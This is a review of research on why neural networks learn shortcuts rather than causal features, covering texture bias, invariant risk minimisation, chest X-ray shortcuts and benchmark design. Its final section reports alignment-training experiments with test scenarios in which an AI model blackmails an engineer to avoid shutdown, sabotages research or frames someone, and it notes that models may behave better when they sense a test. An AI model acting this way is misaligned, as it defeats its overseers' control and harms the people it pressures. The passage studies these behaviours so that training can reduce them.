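Networks can easily pick up the hospital as a clue to disease. Many networks trained only to detect disease had embeddings that separated hospitals perfectly, including hospitals not in their training data. In 37 of the 47 cases where the score fell, accuracy rose for the patients that the hospital clue would classify correctly and fell for the others.

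A doctor might also reasonably consider how common a disease is at each hospital, which improves average accuracy while the rates stay the same. A lower worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has become worse at reading lung images. Relying on each hospital's disease rate becomes dangerous when the rates change or when a hospital buys a different scanner.

Compton and colleagues also tried discarding X-rays until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but sometimes the networks did worse than those trained on one hospital alone. Adding X-rays from a second hospital nearly always improved detection of enlarged hearts, but rarely of pneumonia, which was much harder for the networks to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on the hospital clue when the disease is easy to see.

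Variety in the training data helps most when it is unrelated to the label, and it helps only with the features that vary. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on the public LAION collection handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's own collection, but handled unusual backgrounds and poses worse. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that even very diverse data may not be enough, because unobserved causes can still change between training and use.

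### Cropping, distorting and repainting

Researchers can also create variety by altering existing pictures, which is called augmentation. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) began by testing whether convolutional networks had a built-in difficulty with shape. They trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design did not prevent them from learning shape.

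The usual training procedure favoured texture because it shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of the area. A small piece of a cat contains fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four network designs they tested, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

They then added other changes to ResNet-50's training one at a time. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it. The answers are for the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

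| Change to training | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random crops) | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
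| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of pictures that the network classified by shape more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias did not come only from fewer classifications by texture. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Texture helps identify objects in those photographs, so a network that ignores it loses useful information.

Repainting has a stronger effect. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues made a training set by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. To check that this removed texture as a clue, they trained the network restricted to 9-pixel patches on the repainted pictures. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 10% of them, compared with 70% for ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 trained only on repainted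 pictures correctly classified 60% of ordinary photographs, 16 percentage points fewer than usual. Training on both kinds and then again on ordinary photographs removed this loss of accuracy.

Repainting may teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it much about shape. When Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture from test pictures, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it does after training on repainted pictures. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that repainting makes networks better at recognising damaged pictures because it is a strong form of augmentation, and that the increase in shape bias is "mostly an unrelated byproduct". *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extended the method to networks that label every part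 of a scene, dividing each picture into up to 32 irregular cells and repainting them in the styles of different paintings.

Augmentation works by supplying causal knowledge that the photographs lack. Someone who distorts the colours in a photograph of a cat already knows that a blue cat would still be a cat. The same distortion could do harm when applied to photographs of skin, where colour may be a symptom.

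### Labels and descriptions

ImageNet includes many dog breeds, which often have similar outlines but different coats. Hermann and colleagues suspected that labels this specific lead networks to rely on texture. They tested this by training networks without labels, for example to recognise how far a picture had been rotated. Some of these methods reduced texture bias and others increased it, but every network still classified most test pictures by texture.

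This result weakens the explanation but does not rule it out. Hermann and colleagues had to retrain the final layers so the networks could name objects, and those layers could have learned to favour texture. A more direct test would use the same photographs twice, labelled once by breed and once as "dog". Labels can also contain information about ancestry, as BioCLIP 2's do.

A written description can provide more information than a label. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used a language model to embed a description of each class. They then trained an image network with the loss

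$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2$$

Here $S_v$ contains the similarities between the embeddings of $N$ pictures, $S_l$ contains the similarities between the descriptions of their classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This term pushes the network to treat two pictures as alike if their classes' descriptions are alike. Another version instead passed each picture's embedding through part of a language model before classifying it.

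The researchers tested both on groups of images that conflicted with a shortcut in the training data. One training set contained mostly portraits of blonde women and of men who were not blonde. Another contained mostly pictures of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

| Conflicting group | No language | Descriptions | Part of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
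| Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Language helped in every group, but the networks still classified waterbirds on land far less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, so they were still following the background. In a third test, each of ten classes had its own colour tint during training. Language raised accuracy only from 16.5% to about 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. The version with part of a language model also used a different training algorithm, so some of its advantage may not come from language.

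### More data, larger models and longer reasoning

More data of the same kind seems to do little to change which features a model uses. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures or fewer fall along the same line as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million, when accuracy on unusual pictures is plotted against accuracy on ordinary ones. Adding data raises both accuracies along this line but doesn't lift a model above it.

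*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP's unusually good results under new conditions come mainly from the choice of training pictures. It also tested the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function, and ruled them out as explanations.

*Think Twice* (2023) compared language models that answer questions about a passage of text. Reliance on shortcuts generally fell as the models and their training data grew, with exceptions such as RoBERTa-Large on one of the shortcuts. Training on many different tasks did not reliably help. It brought Flan-T5 almost to the human level, but a similar model, T0, relied on shortcuts more than models trained on a single biased set of questions. The models differ in several ways at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

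Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely on less informative facts. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned for longer, they became less accurate, relying less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning, so the effect depends on the model. Sleep and stress could plausibly affect grades, and longer reasoning may have given the models more time to think of reasons why they would.

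### Learning from other people's experiments

Intervening, for example by hosing a lawn to see what changes, can reveal causal relationships that observation alone cannot. A model trained on a fixed set of data can't intervene, but its data may include reports by people who did. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested what a model can learn from such reports.

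One study used small simulated worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and different causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn, checked which others changed, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert.

In all of these records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because of a shared cause. In the tests, D lay on the main causal path to E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules, including two that relied on correlations. The network had learned a method for finding causes, but it still had to experiment during the test because observing the new world was not enough.

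In another experiment, the network had to pick the object that stood out from the rest. During training, the right object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations, and the explanations alone determined which feature these networks later used. Those that learned explanations mentioning only shape chose by shape, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

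Lampinen and colleagues also gave the language model Chinchilla four examples of similar experiments in its prompt. Chinchilla could apply the method to a feature that had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Text on the internet contains many reports of experiments, from scientific papers to programmers' accounts of finding a bug, so a model trained on it receives evidence from interventions it did not make. However, the simulated worlds had few variables and no feedback loops, and in real life it is rarely possible to test everything once.

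### What each kind of input reveals

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* compared photographs, medical images and satellite images using a single network design, ResNet-50. When everyday photographs had only one cue left, the network kept the most accuracy with shape, less with texture and almost none with colour. For satellite images, colour mattered as well as texture. But the labels differed along with the images, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

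The input also limits which causes a model could discover. A photograph of an animal shows its outside, which reflects how it grows and moves, but not its organs or genes. It also shows the surroundings, which a model can often use as a shortcut. A sound recording depends on the size and structure of whatever made the sound, and on the microphone, as the electrical hum in the marine recordings illustrates. Video adds the order of events, such as a ball moving after a foot strikes it.

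DNA and protein sequences contain the best record of descent, especially when aligned, but they reveal little directly about where an animal lives or how it behaves. Text can state a cause explicitly, for example that dolphins descend from land mammals, which no photograph can show. But text can also repeat errors, and a model may learn the wording instead of the claim. These differences follow from what the inputs contain, but measuring how much they matter would require training similar models on the same animals with each kind of input.

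### Does language change vision, or vision change language?

Chatbots that accept images have a higher shape bias than older image networks, but most of this preference for shape seems to come from the image network inside them rather than from the language model attached to it. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 such chatbots with their image networks. The difference in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points and averaged almost exactly zero. Two chatbots had a significantly higher shape bias than their image network, two had a significantly lower one, and the other seven showed no clear change. CLIP, an image network, already scores about 60% by itself.

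The language model made the answers more one-sided. In three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined closely, nearly all the confidence went to a single answer, although the image network had passed on information about both shape and texture. In one of the three, the shape and texture answers were the top two guesses in only 17.7% of cases. Instructions to use texture also changed the answers more than instructions to use shape did. Instructions have a similarly limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

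Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, looked for an effect in the other direction. They compared seven language models with versions of the same models that had been further trained on pictures. The models read a written description of a scene, with no picture, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. If the description mentioned a dog, a question might ask whether there was a mammal. To get credit, a model also had to answer correctly when the researchers replaced "mammal" with each of four wrong categories.

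The versions trained on pictures did better in six of the seven pairs. But when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two versions in most pairs did about equally well. The arrangement of concepts inside the models also hardly differed, with similarities between concepts correlating at 0.95 or more within each pair. Both versions matched a reference taxonomy about equally well, with correlations around 0.4. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on pictures helps a model use its knowledge of categories but adds little to that knowledge.

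Training on pictures may help more with categories whose members look alike. Qin and colleagues examined the pair of models with the most noticeable gap. The model trained on pictures did better on visually similar categories, such as horses and other equines, than on varied ones such as animals. This link was weaker and not statistically significant in the text-only model, but the two estimates are too uncertain to be sure that they differ. The improvement might also come from practice with this type of question rather than from the pictures themselves, because training on pictures usually includes many questions about scenes. Qin and colleagues found that most of the models could not answer without the description, which rules out memorised answers but not the benefit of practice.

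### The conditions compared

The table summarises the direction of each effect. Many of the experiments compare shape with texture, which are both surface features.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agrees with the label more often | Towards the shortcut | Strong | Experiment and proofs for simplified models |
| More weight on conflicting examples | Away from the shortcut in small networks, much less in large ones | Moderate | Experiment |
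| Data from a second source with a different disease rate | Often towards the source as a shortcut | Strong for chest X-rays | Experiment |
| Random crops | Towards texture | Strong, in four network designs | Experiment |
| Distorted colours, blur and noise | Towards shape | Strong | Experiment |
| Repainted pictures | Away from texture; less clearly towards better use of shape | Strong for texture, weak for shape | Experiment |
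| Fine labels, such as dog breeds | Perhaps towards texture | Weak | Indirect experiment |
| Labels that contain taxonomy | Slightly towards kind | Weak | Small experiment |
| Written descriptions of classes | Somewhat away from the shortcut | Moderate | Experiment |
| More data of the same kind | Little change | Moderate | Experiment and model comparison |
| Larger language models | Usually away from shortcuts | Weak | Model comparison |
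| Longer reasoning | Towards misleading features in some models, away in others | Moderate | Experiment |
| Records of experiments | Towards causes, if the model can also experiment | Strong in small simulated worlds | Experiment |
| Explanations | Towards whichever feature they mention | Strong in small simulated worlds | Experiment |
| Photographs, medical or satellite images | Towards whichever cue predicts the labels | Moderate | Comparison across datasets |
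| Language model added to an image network | No consistent direction | Moderate | Comparison of matched models |
| Language model trained further on pictures | Little change in knowledge of categories, better use of it | Moderate | Comparison of matched models |

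## Do concepts that follow causes work better under new conditions?

Concepts that follow causes work better if conditions change so much that the other patterns a model could use no longer hold. After a smaller change, a model that uses every helpful pattern, causal or not, is usually more accurate.

### How large a change it takes

Suppose a clinic wants to predict how severe a patient's lung disease is. It knows how much the patient has smoked, $X_1$, and the result of a breathing test, $X_2$. Smoking makes the disease worse, and the disease affects the test result. In suitable units,

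$$Y = X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 = Y + n$$

where $Y$ is the severity, $e$ is everything else that affects it, and $n$ is the test's measurement error. Both $e$ and $n$ are random, independent and zero on average. The variance of $e$ is 1 everywhere, but the variance of $n$, written $s$, depends on the clinic's machine. This clinic has a good one, with $s = 0.1$.

The best linear predictor gives the test a weight $w$ and smoking the rest, so its prediction is $(1-w)X_1 + wX_2$. Subtracting this from $Y$ leaves $(1-w)e - wn$, so the average squared error is

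$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 s$$

The error is smallest when $w = 1/(1+s)$, which is 0.91 for this clinic, so a model trained on the clinic's records will rely mostly on the test. The table shows how this predictor and two others perform without retraining at clinics with worse machines.

| Weight on the test | Error at $s = 0.1$ | Error at $s = 1$ | Error at $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (smoking only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
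| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 0.91 (best at the first clinic) | 0.09 | 0.83 | 8.27 |

When the variance of the measurement error is ten times as large, the trained predictor still beats the one that uses only the cause. It does worse than that predictor when $s$ exceeds 1.2, and at $s = 10$ it fails badly.

Predicting from smoking alone has the best worst case, because any weight on the test lets the error grow without limit as machines get worse. But the worst case may never happen, and someone who knows that no clinic's machine has $s$ above 1 can choose a weight of 0.5 and guarantee an error of at most 0.5. Richens and Everitt's theorem is similarly restricted, since it covers only agents that cope with a very wide range of changes.

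In this example the cause is reliable and the effect is not, but effects can be reliable too. A photograph of a wolf shows effects of being a wolf, such as its teeth, and things that tend to be near wolves, such as snow. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) calls an effect of the thing being predicted "anti-causal", and researchers in this field usually use "causal features" to mean only its causes. A wolf's teeth are not a causal feature by that definition, although a concept that follows the causal kind should use them. Evidence against causal features in this narrow sense is therefore only partly evidence against concepts that follow causal kinds.

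### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published invariant causal prediction, a procedure that uses data from several environments to find causes. It relies on the principle that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when something interferes with any variable except the outcome. The procedure tests every set of features and keeps a set if the outcome's distribution given those features is the same in every environment. It then reports the features common to all the sets it kept.

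Suppose a second clinic has $s = 1$ and patients who smoke more. Smoking alone passes, because severity is smoking plus the same random spread at both clinics. Any set that includes the test fails. With both features, for example, the best weight on the test is 0.91 at one clinic and 0.5 at the other. The empty set also fails, because the second clinic's patients are sicker on average. The procedure therefore reports smoking. But if patients at the two clinics smoked equally, the empty set would also pass. No feature would belong to every set that passes, so the procedure would report nothing.

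Testing sets of features doesn't work for photographs, in which no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed learning the features instead. A function $\phi$ turns the input into features, and a second function $f$ makes a prediction from them. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the goal is

$$\min_{\phi,\,f}\ \sum_e R^e(f\circ\phi)\quad\text{where } f \text{ is the best predictor from } \phi \text{ in every environment at once}$$

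In the clinic example, this condition rules out features that include the test, because the best way to use it differs between clinics.

The condition is too hard to enforce exactly in a neural network. The practical version treats the output of $\phi$ as the prediction and adds a penalty:

$$\sum_e\left[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(c\,\phi)}{\partial c}\Big|_{c=1}\right)^2\right]$$

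Here $c$ scales all the predictions up or down, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no slight change in scale would reduce the loss in any environment.

The paper's best-known test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that relies only on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 90% of the pictures in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A model trained the ordinary way classified 17% of the test pictures correctly, and one trained with invariant risk minimisation classified 67% correctly.

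Later work found serious problems with the method. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a model of data with some invariant features and some spurious ones, meaning features whose relation to the label changes between environments. For linear predictors, the method can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features. For example, suppose two marks on an X-ray, such as the typeface and the position of a label, are both correlated with a disease that is equally common at two hospitals. The first mark matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at the other, while the second matches 80% at the first hospital and 90% at the other. If the marks err independently, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time at either hospital. The number of marks that point to disease therefore has the same relation to disease at both hospitals,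 so it appears invariant even though it may be unrelated to disease at a third.

Real pictures contain many more than two spurious features, and researchers rarely have more than a few environments. The same paper shows that a non-linear predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinary predictor on data far from the training examples. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical version of the method can miss the right invariance even in simple problems like the coloured digits, and then do worse than ordinary training.

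Ordinary training is also hard to beat outside such artificial problems. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for coping with new conditions on seven collections of images. Carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as any of them. Average results may hide some benefit, though. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a method that did about as well as its rivals on average but better than all of them in the worst environment.

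Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces, since nobody can measure accuracy under conditions that haven't arisen yet. Choosing is still difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of correcting networks that use shortcuts. On one set of medical images, corrected networks with similar scores on the selection data had noticeably different scores on the test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected network. The network with the highest selection score was still the best choice. But when software rather than people had identified the shortcut, selecting by score was about as good as choosing at random.

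### Sixteen prediction tasks

Image experiments rarely show which features a network uses, but with a table of facts about people, researchers can choose exactly which columns a model receives. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used this approach on 16 tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes or death in hospital. The new domain might be a different group of people or a different place.

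The researchers used published studies and expert advice to sort the features by causal role. For diabetes, the clearly causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" group added features such as obesity and diet, which can affect diabetes but can also change because of it. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely.

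In all 16 tasks, models given every feature were at least as accurate as models given either causal group, in both the original and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the causal models' accuracy also fell significantly more in the new domain than that of models with every feature. It fell less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, because the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

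Algorithms designed to find causes did not help. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks on which Nastl and Hardt could run it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly a result. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat a standard model that used the arguably causal features.

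Part of this result is explained by how little information the causal features gave the models. The clearly causal group for death in hospital had 5 features out of 7,491, and in various tasks, models restricted to the clearly causal features often predicted the same answer for everyone. But Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The few that did were all in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

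Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted the theory. It guarantees only the best worst-case performance, and only if the data include every direct cause and the causal relation stays the same. They doubt that data like theirs meet these conditions. Causal relations can also vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

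### Why the causal features lost

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in the income task, were related to the outcome in ways that changed a great deal between domains, while many non-causal features had stable relations to it. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged some causes or lacked data on other variables that affected both features and outcome. They also simulated data in which the effect of the non-causal features reversed in the new domain, and the causal predictor performed better on these data.

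Their explanation is plausible, but it does little to support the practical advice. If experts with access to the research literature choose features whose relations turn out to be unstable, a developer following the same procedure will probably do no better.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden common causes in particular. Suppose the severity of lung disease is the sum of smoking and air pollution, and nobody has measured pollution. In one town, people smoke about 1 unit and pollution adds 5, so the average severity is 6. In another, people smoke about 3 units and pollution adds 1, so the average is 4. Within each town, heavier smokers are sicker. But in the pooled data heavier smoking goes with milder disease, so a model given only smoking, a true cause, learns the wrong direction for its effect. Adding the number of air purifiers in each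 home would improve the model's predictions, because purifiers are more common where pollution is high, even though they don't cause the disease.

In *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give accuracies in new domains for Nastl and Hardt's three groups of features. The first two methods, both standard, are Group DRO, which tries to reduce error in the group where it is highest, and VREx, which penalises differences in error between environments.

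| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst with the narrow causal group. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against using a strict list of causes than for including everything.

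Developers can sometimes avoid guessing, because the new clinic may have a few patients whose diagnoses are known. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when such examples are enough. In their example, a doctor wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in the new population, and another may or may not. The doctor can train one predictor on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then use the patients with known diagnoses to choose between them.

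For linear predictors, they prove that choosing reliably among $M$ candidates requires on the order of $\log M/\Delta$ labelled examples, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best and next-best candidates. No method can succeed with many fewer. In the first clinic example, the trained predictor and smoking alone differ in error by 0.17 at $s = 1$ and by 7.27 at $s = 10$. If the other constants in the formula stayed the same, choosing correctly would take about 44 times as many patients at $s = 1$ as at $s = 10$. Large changes therefore make causal knowledge more valuable and easier to use. When the change is small, the better predictor is hard to identify, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

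### Do standard tests contain the changes that matter?

A possible reply to these disappointing results is that the tests did too little to penalize shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, using a pattern called accuracy on the line. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate under training conditions are also more accurate under new ones, in a nearly linear relationship.

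At a clinic with $s = 0.2$, the three predictors in the clinic table have errors of 1, 0.30 and 0.17, so the one that relies most on the test is still the best. At $s = 10$ the order reverses. A researcher who tested only at $s = 0.2$ would see no harm in relying on the test, because the change was too small to reveal any. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when conditions change in a way that exposes reliance on a spurious feature. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy on the line, so good results on them are not evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts. They recommend building tests from events that change conditions drastically, such as a pandemic.

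They call the existing benchmarks "misspecified", which is fair if the purpose is to detect shortcuts. But many of the benchmarks contain real changes, such as a move from one hospital to another. If shortcuts rarely hurt performance on them, shortcuts may also rarely hurt it in practice, at least on average. An average could still hide worse results for some of the people or pictures in a test.

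### Chest X-rays

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% of those from the other. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the network scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a third hospital it scored 0.82. A rule based only on which system an X-ray came from would have scored 0.86 on the pooled data, and networks could identify the system almost perfectly. One clue to the system was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

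A treatment can also become a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the figure were 80%, a model that relied only on tubes would find 80% of collapsed lungs in a test on similar data, but it would find none in undiagnosed patients, the ones who need the model. Like the breathing test, the tube is an effect of the condition, but it also depends on what a doctor has done.

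Both models were research projects, and networks have improved since then, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem remains. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using four collections, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Overall, accuracy on the familiar collections correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the new one. They then searched for a large subset of the new X-rays on which the correlation was negative, and found one of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, on which it was −0.60. For these X-rays, choosing the network that did best on familiar data would tend to mean choosing a worse one. The overall correlation was still positive because networks that did better on familiar data also tended to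 do better on the remaining quarter, by enough to outweigh their losses on the rest.

A search for a negative correlation might find one by luck, so the researchers chose the X-rays using some of the networks and measured the correlation on other networks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the X-rays that networks most often got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The share of healthy patients doesn't explain it either, since normal X-rays made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole collection. Patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs were overrepresented in the subset.

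However, the study does not identify a shortcut that the networks used. The negative correlation shows that whatever helped on the familiar X-rays hurt on these, and a shortcut is the most obvious explanation but not the only one. Such subsets also varied widely in size between tasks. They made up about half of a collection of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, but only 6% of a set of drawings of objects. Most of the networks were older designs, so the study is weaker evidence about the largest current models, although the versions of CLIP tested on CounterAnimal also lost accuracy on unusual backgrounds.

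### Training a model to behave well

A developer who trains a chatbot to behave well needs the training to carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, using fictional situations in which an AI model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can use an engineer's affair to blackmail the engineer, who is about to shut it down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

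The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across the three tests and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
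| More of the above | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

The first set of examples had surprisingly little effect, even though each showed an AI model behaving well in a situation much like the test. Adding an explanation of why the behaviour was right made the examples far more effective. In the last set, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. These examples looked much less like the tests but worked just as well with a small fraction of the text.

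The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a much broader range of misconduct than the tests. Training on situations like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training.

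One can interpret these results in terms of kinds, though Kutasov and colleagues do not. A model trained only on situations like the tests might learn a concept such as "stories where an AI finds a compromising email", which groups situations by how they look. Blackmail, sabotage and false accusation look different but are wrong for related reasons, so a model that grouped actions by those reasons could recognise a wrong action it had not seen before. The comparison with biology is loose, because descent produces the traits that mammals share, whereas the reasons why actions are wrong do not produce the actions.

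The experiments don't establish this interpretation, because the advice examples differed from the others in both the reasoning and the situations. One comparison helps separate the two. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misconduct on the tests rose to 19%. The dilemmas were of the same kind, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. But that comparison used the original tests rather than the audit, and the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways besides their reasons.

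Variety also helps by itself. In another experiment, the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded software tools to ordinary training conversations. Misconduct on the tests then fell faster during training, although the users' requests were the same. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends broadening both the decisions that such training covers and the contexts in which they arise. Training might also have made the models better at noticing that they were in a test, which would lower the measured misconduct without changing what they do elsewhere.

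Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that explanations shape what a model learns. They trained models on documents about the values an AI should have, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. Models trained on documents about different values showed different values in new situations. The examples of good behaviour evidently fitted more than one rule, and the documents helped determine which rule the model learned. Lampinen and colleagues' networks likewise chose by shape or by texture depending on the explanations they had learned.

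These methods have not solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A conflict test could show more directly what a model has learned. Researchers could give the model a situation that resembles the blackmail story, except that the model should tell a manager about the email because it reveals a safety hazard. They could also give the model a dull request to round a figure in a way that would deceive investors. A model that groups situations by appearance would tend to keep quiet about the hazard and round the figure.
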